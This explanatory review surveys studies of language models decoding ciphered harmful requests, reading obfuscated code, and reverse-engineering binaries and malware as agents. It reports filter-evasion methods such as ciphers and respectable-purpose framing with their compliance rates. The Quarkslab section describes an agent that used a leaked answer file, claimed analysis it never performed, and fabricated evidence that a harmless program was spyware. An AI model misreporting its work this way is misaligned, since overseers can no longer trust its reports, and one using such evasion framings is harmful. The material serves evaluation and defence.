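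Some failures to decode are mistakes rather than refusals. Maskey and colleagues also measured BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching runs of words. In the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% on harmless texts to 64% on harmful ones, and its BLEU score fell by almost as much, from 1.00 to 0.65. This suggests that Claude either decoded a harmful instruction perfectly or produced nothing like it, as one would expect from refusals. In Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but BLEU fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude seems to have decoded most of the harmful text in Atbash with small mistakes. The harmless and harmful texts also differed in subject and style, so harm may not explain the whole gap.

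Partial decoding is hard to score in these experiments. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, explains that many harmful requests share the same opening words, so a reply that reproduces the opening can match 90% of the original's characters and still lack the harmful part. The researchers therefore generally require the important words to match as well, unless the reply contains the whole request. They also treat an ability they couldn't measure as unknown rather than zero.

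### Filters before and after decoding

Maskey and colleagues then added filters to GPT-4o. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, made almost no difference when it checked only the encrypted input. GPT-4o still exactly decoded 41% of the harmful instructions, compared with 42% without a filter. When Llama Guard also checked the output, that figure fell to 5%, and the exact decoding rate for harmful answers fell from 47% to 12%. GPT-4o decoded harmless text about as well as before.

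The same classifier checked the input and the output, but by the time it checked the output, GPT-4o had turned the cipher into English. As the earlier discussion of Base64 suggested, a filter can do much better when something decodes the text first. The researchers see a drawback in the output filter because it also prevented the model from decoding harmful instructions, which they consider a legitimate task. A moderator, for example, might well need to know what an encrypted message says.

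Another experiment tested a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, which is close to refusing whatever looks unreadable. The filter cut GPT-4o's decoding of harmless text from 48% to 26%. It blocked most text in the Caesar and Atbash ciphers, whether or not it was harmful, but let almost all Morse code through.

An output filter cannot check decoded text that never appears in the output. A chat model has to write an answer, but an agent can run an encoded file without printing its contents.

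### Disguises that a model can still read

Maskey and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3,312 cases. They rewrote 81 harmful requests using 13 techniques, each targeting one of four "checkpoints". The checkpoints are defined by whether a safety check applies to the input or the output, and whether it covers wording or intent. The researchers couldn't observe these checks inside commercial systems, and they describe the scheme as a useful abstraction.

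None of the techniques uses Base64 or a cipher. The closest are leetspeak, splitting the request into pieces that the model has to join, and indirect phrasing. These target the first checkpoint, which covers the wording of the input. The researchers graded each reply from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance, divided the grade by three and averaged the results, so 100% would mean full compliance every time.

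| Form of request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
| Leetspeak | 6.6% | 5.3% | 14.8% |
| Split into pieces | 7.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Indirect phrasing | 16.5% | 15.2% | 34.2% |

Requests written in leetspeak or split into parts scored slightly lower than plain English requests on all three models. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that such tricks now make models suspicious, and they quote a reply in which Claude remarked on the user's attempt to break up the request. They may be right, but some of the differences are tiny. With 81 requests, changing one reply from full refusal to full compliance would move the average by 1.2 points, more than either difference for GPT-5. The researchers also didn't test harmless requests in leetspeak, so the models may react to the disguise regardless of the content.

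The models did much worse when a request came with a respectable purpose, such as research or crime prevention, with scores rising to 62% for GPT-5, 45% for Claude and 72% for Gemini. Techniques aimed at the output checks also included a respectable purpose, and they mostly scored higher still. These rewritings account for most of the study's overall figures, 22.6% full compliance and 52.7% on the weighted scale, so neither figure is an estimate of how models handle encoded text.

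The requests with a respectable purpose were in ordinary English, which the models could read without trouble, so any failure was in judging whether the answer would do harm. That judgement is often debatable. Some of the requests were rewritten to be about detecting a crime instead of committing it, and a detailed answer could help either a criminal or an investigator. Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the replies, including its own, and agreed with the researchers' manual labels on 91 of 100.

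## Tests of reading obfuscated code without tools

All of an obfuscated program's code is visible, but the reader still has to work out what it does. The program has no hidden plain version, unlike a Base64 request, which becomes ordinary English once correctly decoded. In the experiments below, researchers gave models only the text of a program. The models couldn't run it or open it in an analysis tool.

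### How obfuscators change a program

This short Python function adds up a list of prices and subtracts a discount:

```python
def total_price(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total - discount
```

Renaming replaces the programmer's names with meaningless ones:

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        c = c + d
    return c - b
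```

The steps are the same, but nothing indicates that the numbers are prices. An obfuscator can also choose misleading names. If it called the function `longest_word` and the list `words`, a hasty reader might not notice that the function adds numbers.

Dead code never runs or never affects the result. An obfuscator can put it behind an opaque predicate, a condition that looks uncertain but always gives the same answer:

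```python
    for d in a:
        if d * d < 0:
            c = 0
        c = c + d
```

The square of a price is never negative, so the program never resets `c`.

Control-flow flattening hides the order of the steps. It cuts the function into blocks, places them side by side in one loop, and uses a number to select the next block:

```python
def f(a, b):
    state = 0
    while state != 3:
        if state == 0:
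            c, i = 0, 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if i < len(a) else 3
        elif state == 2:
            c, i = c + a[i], i + 1
            state = 1
    return c - b
```

Block 1 checks whether any prices are left, and block 2 adds the next price and goes back to block 1. Three blocks are easy to follow, but a longer function can have dozens, numbered in no particular order.

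Virtualization, the virtual machine protection described earlier, translates the program into a private instruction format. Here it hides the calculation `2 * x + 5`:

```python
def f(x):
    program = [(7, 2), (3, 5)]
    for op, n in program:
        if op == 7:
            x = x * n
        elif op == 3:
            x = x + n
    return x
```

The reader must work out from the interpreter that 7 means "multiply" and 3 means "add" before the list makes sense. Commercial products do this to machine code, with far more instructions. *OASIF* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that obfuscated code often grows to hundreds of thousands of instructions, more than most open-source models can take in at once.

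Obfuscators can also disguise arithmetic. For whole numbers, `a + b` equals `(a ^ b) + 2 * (a & b)`, where `^` and `&` compare the two numbers bit by bit. With 5 and 3, the longer version gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8.

### Predicting what a function returns

One way to test whether someone understands a function is to give them an input and ask for the exact output. An earlier study gave this task to 50 computer science undergraduates, using 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines in Python and JavaScript. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same functions to seven small language models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They asked each model each question 25 times. The prompts ranged from one that asked the model to trace the code line by line to one that limited its reply to 50 tokens.

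| Correct answers | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 7B | 64% | 64% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45% | 44% | 34% | 38% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 23% | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| All students | 40% | 39% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| Most experienced students | 40% | 44% | 56% | 40% | 38% |

R1-Qwen 7B and SmolLM3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Qwen, a Qwen model, to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Both R1-Qwen and SmolLM3 did about as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by 11 or 12 points. Most of R1-Qwen's loss was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell from 70% to 65%. The test used ten functions in each language, so a few difficult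 ones could account for much of the difference.

Misleading names hardly affected the students as a group, and the most experienced students did best with them. Le and colleagues suggest that these students paid more attention to the code's structure than to its names. The result is fragile, however, because the published percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 answers.

Flattening lowered the scores of the students and of both reasoning models. The models correctly predicted a flattened Python function's output less often when the function had more blocks, although the correlation was weak. The reasoning models tended to fail on the functions the students found hard, while the other models' failures had almost no relation to the students'.

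The weaker models' low averages are partly due to the prompts. Phi-4 Mini, another reasoning model, averaged 6% on the original functions and got none right with the basic prompt. When Le and colleagues asked it to trace the code line by line and showed it an example, it got 65% right. Testing it with only the basic prompt would have greatly underestimated its ability to read code.

### Confident wrong answers

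Le and colleagues also tested whether misleading names make models confidently wrong, using nine models and a larger set of 50 functions. They measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own response. They counted a wrong answer as confident if this average probability was at least one standard deviation above the model's mean under the same conditions.

Misleading names had a clear effect only when the new names were especially far in meaning from the originals and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on the names as it wrote its response. In the 80 cases where both were true, accuracy was 21% and 10% of the answers were confidently wrong. In a comparison group of 202 answers where both measures were low, the figures were 32% and 5%.

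The difference in confident errors is therefore 8 answers out of 80 versus 10 out of 202, which is weak evidence. Misleading names also didn't make the models more confident in general. Compared with meaningless names, they raised the average confidence of wrong answers on 24 functions and lowered it on 26. There is better evidence that misleading names make the stronger models wrong more often. Even so, a user can't rely on a confident explanation as a sign that the names didn't mislead the model.

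### Translating protected code

Larger models have done much better on a different task. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate functions from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, then ran tests on the translations. They obfuscated the functions in five ways: two kinds of renaming, dead code, the removal of comments and formatting, and CodeCipher, a method that learns changes intended to confuse language models. In one condition, each model first rewrote the obfuscated code into a more readable form, then translated its rewrite.

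| Translations that passed the tests | Plain | Obfuscated | Restored by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder did about as well on obfuscated code as on plain code. Six of the seven models did worse when the code was restored first, and only Qwen2.5-Coder did better. In one case, the restoring model misnamed a loop counter and changed where the loop ended, so the program left out a value. Restoration sometimes helped. GPT-4.1 mistranslated a search function after an obfuscator replaced `low`, `high` and `mid` with single letters, but translated it correctly once the names were restored.

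Wen and colleagues calculate that, for GPT-4.1, restoration repaired 70% of the translations that obfuscation had broken and spoiled 8% of those that had survived. They subtract the second figure from the first and report a large net benefit, but far more translations survived than broke. If 95 out of 100 survived, restoration would spoil about eight of them and repair three or four of the other five. They recommend translating the obfuscated code directly and restoring it only if the translation fails its tests, but someone inspecting an unknown file usually has no such tests.

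The models may have reached the 90% scores without deeply understanding the code. The functions came from versions of HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 small programming problems that the models may have seen in training. HumanEval problems normally include an English description of what the function should do, and some of the obfuscated inputs may have kept it. A model can also translate much of a program line by line, including meaningless names and dead code, without working out what the program is for.

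Some scores also reflect how a model writes its answers. CodeLlama 70B did far worse than the 7B version even on plain code, perhaps because it often offered several alternative solutions with explanations. R1-Qwen 14B scored 13 points higher when the code was obfuscated, though obfuscation is unlikely to have made the code that much easier to understand.

### Finding vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Finding one is closer to a malware analyst's work than translation is, because the model has to notice what a program does wrong. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 files with known vulnerabilities. The files were in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. A model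 succeeded if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it also listed others that weren't there.

For DeepSeek-R1, the success rate depended heavily on the transformation:

| Language | Original | Renamed | Flattened | Partly moved to another language | Virtualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 78% | 75% | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| C++ | 24% | 18% | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| C | 29% | 24% | 30% | 16% | 5% |

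After virtualization, DeepSeek-R1 missed most of the vulnerabilities it had found in the C and C++ programs. The Solidity programs may have been easier because they averaged 35 lines, compared with 172 for C++ and 256 for C, and contained only nine types of vulnerability.

Milder transformations worsened some results and improved others. Across all models, obfuscation caused a model to miss a vulnerability it had previously found in 7.5% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the language. In another 6.4% to 8.1%, the model found one it had missed. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes removes misleading clues. Some answers might also have changed after any rewrite of the file, even one that didn't make the code harder to understand.

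The figures for virtualization may overstate how often models missed vulnerabilities, because GPT-4o did all the obfuscating and turning a 250-line C file into a working virtual machine is hard. If GPT-4o accidentally removed the vulnerability, a model that correctly reported nothing would count as having missed it. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by using dedicated obfuscators and running each program to check that it still behaved the same.

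Li and colleagues report that reasoning models generally did better on the original code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, were more likely to stop detecting a vulnerability after obfuscation. Their results only weakly support the claim about the original code. The study includes six pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model of the same size, which gives 24 comparisons across the four languages. On the original code, the reasoning model did better in 8 comparisons and worse in 13.

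### Why the results differ

Wen and colleagues conclude that strong models can work directly on obfuscated code, while Li and colleagues warn that obfuscation can hide vulnerabilities even from capable models. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the transformations they tested. Wen and colleagues didn't test flattening or virtualization, and Li and colleagues found that virtualization harmed detection much more than renaming did. Both studies tested R1-Qwen 14B. In Li and colleagues' study, it detected 52% of the Solidity vulnerabilities in the original code, 55% after renaming and 41% after virtualization.

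The task and the length of the code matter too. Renaming made no difference when R1-Qwen 7B predicted the output of short functions, but the model's success rate at finding vulnerabilities in C files fell from 8% to 2% after renaming. Those files were long enough for names to help the model decide where to look. Both rates are low, however, and the drop amounts to only about nine files.

Newer models may explain some of the rest. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder came out after most of the models in the vulnerability study, but nobody tested them on the virtualized files. Li and colleagues did test two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex, on 40 files chosen because obfuscation had changed the other models' results most. The agents were generally more reliable, but virtualization still made them miss vulnerabilities in C and C++. All three studies used models from 2025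 or earlier, so their scores probably understate how well the best models of late 2026 can read obfuscated code.

### Pseudocode and assembly

Malware analysts rarely have source code. For *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,092 C and C++ programs with six kinds of obfuscation, removed the names and decompiled the results into pseudocode. They then asked models to rewrite the pseudocode as it would have looked without obfuscation.

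Pseudocode usually can't run, so the researchers calculated a similarity score instead of testing whether a rewrite behaved correctly. The score combines a language model's numerical comparison of the two texts with the overlap in their inputs, global variables, function calls and return values. The table gives the score before and after rewriting by DeepSeek-R1 and by ChatDEOB, a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to remove obfuscation.

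| Similarity to the unobfuscated code | Untouched | DeepSeek-R1 | ChatDEOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| False branches and loops | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| Substituted instructions | 86% | 82% | 83% |
| Flattening | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| Disguised arithmetic | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| Opaque predicates | 70% | 63% | 80% |
| Assignments split into steps | 61% | 57% | 85% |

For four of the six transformations, DeepSeek-R1's rewrite was less similar in meaning to the unobfuscated code than the obfuscated input was. But the rewrites were nearly always much easier to read. For flattened code, they lowered a standard estimate of reading effort by 45%. An analyst may trust such a rewrite because it is tidy, even if the model has changed what the program does.

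Combining transformations made the task harder. With one transformation, ChatDEOB had the highest similarity score, at 78%. With all six, its score fell to 58%, below DeepSeek-R1's 63%. These scores don't measure the share of functions understood, because even the untouched input scores between 61% and 86%.

The original names made little difference here as well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7% on pseudocode without them and 70.1% with them. This fits Le and colleagues' finding that reasoning models can manage without useful names but have more trouble with misleading ones.

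Hu and colleagues also tested 500 functions from publicly available malware, including backdoors and trojans, which they compiled with obfuscation and stripped. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the estimated reading effort by about 60%, but it had difficulty preserving the meaning of disguised arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved meaning best. The task was still to rewrite the code, so the scores don't measure whether a model can recognise a harmful function.

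Assembly language is harder to read than pseudocode because it has less structure and many more lines. Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary and obfuscated assembly, using a separate component to compress the long listings first. They then tested whether the models could work out what each instruction in a private format did, like discovering that 7 means "multiply" in the earlier example. The tests used three commercial virtualizers that were not in the training data. With the extra training, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B identified 15.9 percentage points more of the instructions for Code Virtualizer, 16.9 for VMProtect and 5.8 for Themida. An analyst needs to know the instructions, but must then still read the program written in them.

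### Understanding code and recognizing harm

A high comprehension score does not show that a model would recognize malware. Le and colleagues used only self-contained functions, so none of their programs could delete a file or contact a server. Wen and colleagues measured whether a translation worked, so a model could score well by correctly translating a program that deletes backups. Even in the vulnerability study, the models were looking for programmers' mistakes, and malware can do its intended damage without containing any.

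A model with a low score might still flag malware, either because the file calls a suspicious library function or simply because it is obfuscated. Li and colleagues found signs of this when they used a looser scoring rule that counted any reported vulnerability as a success. On the C files, Qwen2.5 14B's success rate rose from 39% on the original code to 80% after renaming. The researchers conclude that obfuscation rarely prevents models from recognizing that a vulnerability exists. But every file in the test had a vulnerability, so a model that reported one in any file with strange names would also have scored well.

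Comprehension scores are more useful for explaining a detector's mistakes. If a model can't determine what a virtualized program does, it has to judge the program by other clues, which an attacker can often change. Le and colleagues warn that malware authors could mislead a model with innocent-looking names, although they didn't test this on malware. An experiment could test how comprehension relates to detection by obfuscating matched harmful and harmless programs in the same way, then asking the model both what each program does and whether it is safe to run.

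## Recovering a program's behaviour with reverse-engineering tools

An agent with a command shell can reverse-engineer a program by searching the file, decompiling the parts that look important, and running pieces of the code to check its guesses. It therefore doesn't have to judge the program from a single listing.

### How an agent works through a binary

Suppose an agent receives a stripped program called `cleanup` and has to report what it does. It usually starts with quick commands such as `file`, which identifies the type of processor and operating system, and `strings`, which prints every run of readable characters. The output of `strings` can reveal file names, web addresses and error messages within seconds. Here it includes a help message about temporary files and the odd word `efdlrwt`. But some strings belong to code that never runs, and the help message is only the programmer's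 description of the program.

The agent then lists the imports, which are the functions the program uses from shared libraries. `cleanup` imports one function that lists a folder's contents and another that deletes files. These imports fit a program that deletes backups, but they fit a legitimate cleaning tool equally well. Some programs include their own copies of library code, so their import lists are nearly empty.

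Next the agent asks for cross-references, the places in the code that use a particular string or function. The cross-reference for `efdlrwt` leads to a short function, which the decompiler shows like this:

```c
void FUN_00101a40(char *param_1) {
  int iVar1 = 0;
  while (param_1[iVar1] != '\0') {
    param_1[iVar1] = param_1[iVar1] ^ 7;
    iVar1 = iVar1 + 1;
  }
}
```

The loop XORs each character's code with 7, so e becomes b and f becomes a. The agent copies the loop into a Python script, runs it on `efdlrwt` and gets `backups`. It now hypothesizes that the program deletes backups as well as temporary files, and follows more cross-references to check whether the decoded word reaches the function that deletes files.

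A decompiler's pseudocode is only approximate. In *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) found that every agent they reviewed relied on decompiled code. If the decompiler misreads an instruction, the agent starts from the same mistake.

Running the program provides a separate check. The agent can create a dummy backup folder in a sealed environment, start `cleanup` and watch whether the folder disappears. A debugger can also read values that exist only while the program runs. To analyse XLoader, a program that steals data, the security company Check Point first gave ChatGPT a decompiler export and then connected it to a live debugger. According to TechRadar's *One of the most devious malware strains might have been cracked*, the debugger supplied encryption keys and decrypted data from memory. The project uncovered 64 hidden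 addresses of the attackers' servers.

If the program was built for a different processor, the agent can run it in an emulator, which imitates that processor in software. An emulator can also run one function by itself, although the function may fail or behave differently without the rest of the system.

An agent can rarely read all the pseudocode of a large program. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) found that the pseudocode often exceeded even the largest model's context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It therefore gives its model only the entry points, key imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of some functions. This makes the work practical, but the model can't judge code that is left out. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrates that content inside a binary can mislead the model analysing it, and that seeing the same string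 in several tools doesn't make it stronger evidence.

### CrackMeBench

A crackme is a small program written as a reverse-engineering exercise. It typically asks for a password, and the player has to find one it accepts. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models 20 crackmes. They generated 12, each from 17 to 54 lines of C, Rust or Go, and took the other eight from a public collection.

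The agents had Ghidra, debuggers, emulators and other standard tools, but no internet access. They had five minutes per puzzle and could submit three answers. The researchers scored each answer by trying it on the original program. In some puzzles the password depended on a username, so the agent had to submit a script that worked for usernames it hadn't seen.

| Puzzles solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
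|---|---|---|---|
| Easier generated (6) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Harder generated (6) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Public (8) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

David and Gervais planned to sort the failures by cause, such as misreading the decompiler's output or finding the password check but failing to work backwards from it. But in all 31 failed runs, the agent ran out of time before submitting anything. All 29 successful runs succeeded on the first submission. The scores therefore depend heavily on speed, and Kimi K2 solved one puzzle with only five seconds left. The researchers report from the logs that some agents had already found the password check but kept exploring instead of submitting an answer.

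One puzzle that none of the three models solved had 28 lines of Rust source. The compiled file was about 383,000 bytes because the compiler had added a lot of Rust's own supporting code. The agents had to find the few relevant functions among many others.

CrackMeBench deliberately excludes malware, whereas BinaryAudit, a benchmark by Grabowski and colleagues, uses planted backdoors. An agent solving a crackme knows there is a password check to find, but someone inspecting an unknown file doesn't know whether it contains anything harmful.

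### Where agents get stuck

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player must recover a secret string called a flag. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. They scored the whole course of each run as well as its result.

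They divided the work into eight stages:

1. Identify the type of file.
2. Map the program's structure.
3. Understand the order in which it makes decisions.
4. Recognize the main calculation.
5. Name that calculation.
6. State the conditions that a correct input must meet.
7. Build a script or other tool that finds the answer.
8. Produce the flag.

Simple rules detect the stages that leave a trace, such as running a disassembler. A language model judges whether the agent reached stages three to six, which concern understanding. It has to quote evidence, and it isn't shown whether the agent found the flag. On a sample of 15 runs, a human expert agreed with 53 of its 60 judgements. In six of the seven disagreements, the model had failed to credit understanding that the expert saw.

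With the standard prompt, solve rates ranged from 45% for a coding version of GPT-5.3 to 62% for Claude Opus 4.7. Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better, though each model tried each puzzle only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The GPT-5.3 model completed the largest share of the stages despite having the lowest solve rate.

On the NYU-CTF puzzles, successful and failed runs first diverged clearly when the agent had to recognize the main calculation:

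| Share of NYU-CTF runs that reached the stage | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the order of decisions | 54% | 54% |
| Recognized the main calculation | 76% | 46% |
| Stated the conditions for a correct input | 49% | 19% |
| Built a solving script or tool | 81% | 54% |

More than half of the failed runs built a solver, so agents often had trouble knowing what the solver should compute. Successful agents tended to move from reading the code to writing a script, while those that failed more often repeated commands and analysed the whole program again.

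Benkraouda and colleagues also gave agents more resources. When they raised the spending limit from $3 to $5 per puzzle, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of the 28 puzzles it had failed. Other models solved 10% to 15% of the puzzles they had failed when given more rounds of planning or told not to give up. The researchers conclude that the agents lack competence more than resources. The agents might have solved some of these puzzles on a second attempt anyway, so the extra resources may have helped even less than these results suggest. But $2 is a small increase, and a much larger one might have helped more.

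Of the successful runs, 85% took less than five minutes. This suggests that the time limit in CrackMeBench explains only some of the failures there, although the puzzles were different.

### What obfuscation costs

In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* measured how much obfuscation slows an agent down. The researchers compiled 22 versions of one small password puzzle using Tigress, an academic obfuscator. Claude Opus 4.6 had IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler, and could write and run its own scripts, but it had to recover the password by static analysis. A second copy of the model supervised the runs, stopped those making no progress, and scored the results.

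Two of the runs hung for technical reasons. Claude recovered the password in eight of the other 20. It succeeded on the unprotected version, four of the six versions with one transformation, three of the six with two, and none of the seven with heavier combinations. The table shows all eight successes and two of the failures.

| Protection | Solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1 min 55 s | $0.43 |
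| Disguised arithmetic | Yes | 2 min 20 s | $0.47 |
| Encoded constants | Yes | 9 min 38 s | $1.65 |
| Encoded constants and disguised arithmetic | Yes | 6 min 13 s | $1.08 |
| Flattening | Yes | 6 min 56 s | $1.27 |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | Yes | 8 min 3 s | $1.47 |
| Virtualization | Yes | 25 min 28 s | $6.00 |
| Virtualization and disguised arithmetic | Yes | 19 min 5 s | $3.85 |
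| Machine code generated at run time | No | 32 min 18 s | $5.90 |
| Two layers of virtualization | No | Stopped | About $6 |

When the program generated its machine code at run time, Claude identified the code that did this but couldn't recover the numbers it needed to work out the password. An agent with a debugger might have read the generated code from memory, so the failure may be partly due to the restriction to static analysis. With two layers of virtualization, Claude worked out much of the outer layer but had used most of its budget by then.

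The researchers repeated the test on six of the solved versions, using Tigress's most aggressive settings, and Claude solved them all again. The cost of solving the version that combined flattening with disguised arithmetic rose from $1.47 to $6.60, and the time rose from 8 minutes to 35. The researchers suggest that flattening makes functions enormous, whereas the pieces of Tigress's virtual machines stay small and easy to analyse. The version with virtualization alone and the unprotected program both cost slightly less on the second run, so small differences in cost mean little.

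Six dollars is a modest price for examining one suspicious file, but not for examining every file a scanning service receives. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. Analysing them all would cost about $315,000 a day at the 43 cents that Elastic paid for its unprotected puzzle, or about $4.4 million a day at six dollars each. The actual cost could be higher, because real malware is usually much larger than a password puzzle.

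Vals AI tested agents on 19 larger programs, which averaged about 17,000 lines of source code. Its developers wrote the programs from scratch, so no model could have seen them in training. They compiled the programs into 262 versions and set six tasks for each. The five models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all had the same tools. The best model completed an average of 4.42 of the six tasks on programs that handle network protocols, but only 2.06 on malware.

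Most of that model's difficulty with malware came from protection. According to the scores Vals AI published for each version, the model averaged about 0.5 tasks out of six on the 32 protected versions of the malware and scored zero on 27 of them. It averaged 4.0 on the four unprotected versions that were otherwise compiled the same way. The model could therefore recover much of the malware's behaviour despite stripping and compiler optimization, but almost none of it once protection was added.

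Vals AI concludes that spending more on a program doesn't improve the score, since agents spent the most on protected programs that they never solved. There was at least one exception, as the most expensive run on protected malware, at $92, was also the only one that completed all six tasks. Some of the zeros may reflect refusals rather than failed analysis, because Vals AI counts an unfinished run as zero whether the model refused to work on malware or couldn't understand it. On malware, none of the other four models averaged more than 0.31 tasks.

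### Limits that the systems share

Radey and colleagues studied how published agents work but did not run their own comparison. They found that many studies leave out obfuscated binaries because models handle them badly. Scores from those studies are likely higher than the agents would get on real malware, which is often obfuscated.

Long programs are another common problem. An agent can split the decompiled code into pieces that fit its context, but it may then miss a connection between a variable in one piece and a function in another. Reading all the code also takes many tokens. In one study that Radey and colleagues cite, each model used between 100 million and 500 million tokens to compare versions of 104 binaries, even after the researchers had removed the code that matched exactly.

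During dynamic analysis, a model may think for so long between commands that the program times out, and the agent can mistake the result for the program's normal behaviour. Emulators work poorly for many specialized devices. Some agents can also run any shell command without a safety check, even though the file they are examining may be malware.

The last problem the review describes is unchecked reasoning. An agent can spend hours on an unimportant part of a binary when a human analyst would have noticed the mistake and moved on. Having a person approve each step can prevent this, but it limits the work to that person's pace.

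### Correct answers without the analysis

The security company Quarkslab asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to recover hidden strings from protected binaries and write a script to extract them. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and some later ones Opus 5. The agent typically located the encrypted data, copied the decoding routine into Python or emulated it, and printed the result. It never removed the obfuscation, because it could usually get the strings without doing so.

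Recovering strings from a program is a sensible method for many purposes. An analyst who wants to know which server the program contacts may only need the decoded address. But a recovered string doesn't show what the program does with it.

In one session, the researchers accidentally left a file containing the correct strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found the file and returned the strings, along with a fluent description of how it had emulated the program's AES decryption (AES is a standard encryption method), although it had never performed the decryption.

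Quarkslab sorted the scripts it received into three groups. Some actually extracted the strings. Others were based on genuine analysis but misdescribed it. One of these was presented as emulating the binary, but it contained no emulator and only printed the answer. According to the session log, the agent had found the answer legitimately, by copying five tables and a formula out of the program and noticing that the formula always gave the same result. The remaining scripts were not based on real analysis, and some used an answer from an earlier session on a similar program.

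A test that compares only the recovered strings would give all three groups full marks, although only the scripts in the first group are likely to work on another file. Experimenters can tell the groups apart by rebuilding the binary with different hidden strings and running the same script again. They can also compare the agent's report with the log of its commands. CrackMeBench does part of this check by testing scripts on hidden usernames, and it keeps the answers outside the agent's workspace.

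A model may also remember a public puzzle's solution from its training. Benkraouda and colleagues tested this by asking models for the flags while giving them only the puzzle descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags (7.4%) exactly, and no model produced a complete NYU-CTF flag. The researchers also renamed NYU-CTF puzzles that each model had solved. Opus 4.7 then solved 92% of its puzzles again, and GPT-5 solved 70%. The researchers attribute the losses to the new names, but they didn't rerun the puzzles under the original names. Some of the losses may be due to chance, because a model that solves a hard puzzle once may fail it the next time.

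Mistakes like these are harder to notice when an agent checks an unknown file for malware, because the user has no correct answer to compare with the report. Quarkslab found that the agent sounded equally confident whether its conclusions were right or invented. In several sessions it described one of the company's harmless test programs as spyware or as malware under remote control, sometimes with fabricated evidence. The program contained anti-tampering code, some of which looks suspicious out of context. In another session the agent searched for code for a 1990s processor called SH2 because a filename contained "sh2", which stood for "string hider, version 2".

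A skilled user can catch some of these errors. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people doing reverse engineering with AI help, found that novices reached expert-level comprehension. It recommends using AI for early summaries of unfamiliar code. It rates finding vulnerabilities as the worst use of AI, because false positives reduced trust and performance. Experts were still needed to check what the AI reported.

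### Rebuilding a backdoor

Researchers at the security company Intezer used agents to write new source code for a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's threat researchers attribute to the Turla hacking group. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, directed the work and that Kimi K3 had three supporting roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which the researchers compiled and compared with the original.

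| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the files 92.8% similar. The rebuilt file also imports the same library functions. This shows that agents can now reconstruct much of the structure of real malware, a far larger job than recovering a password from a 50-line puzzle.

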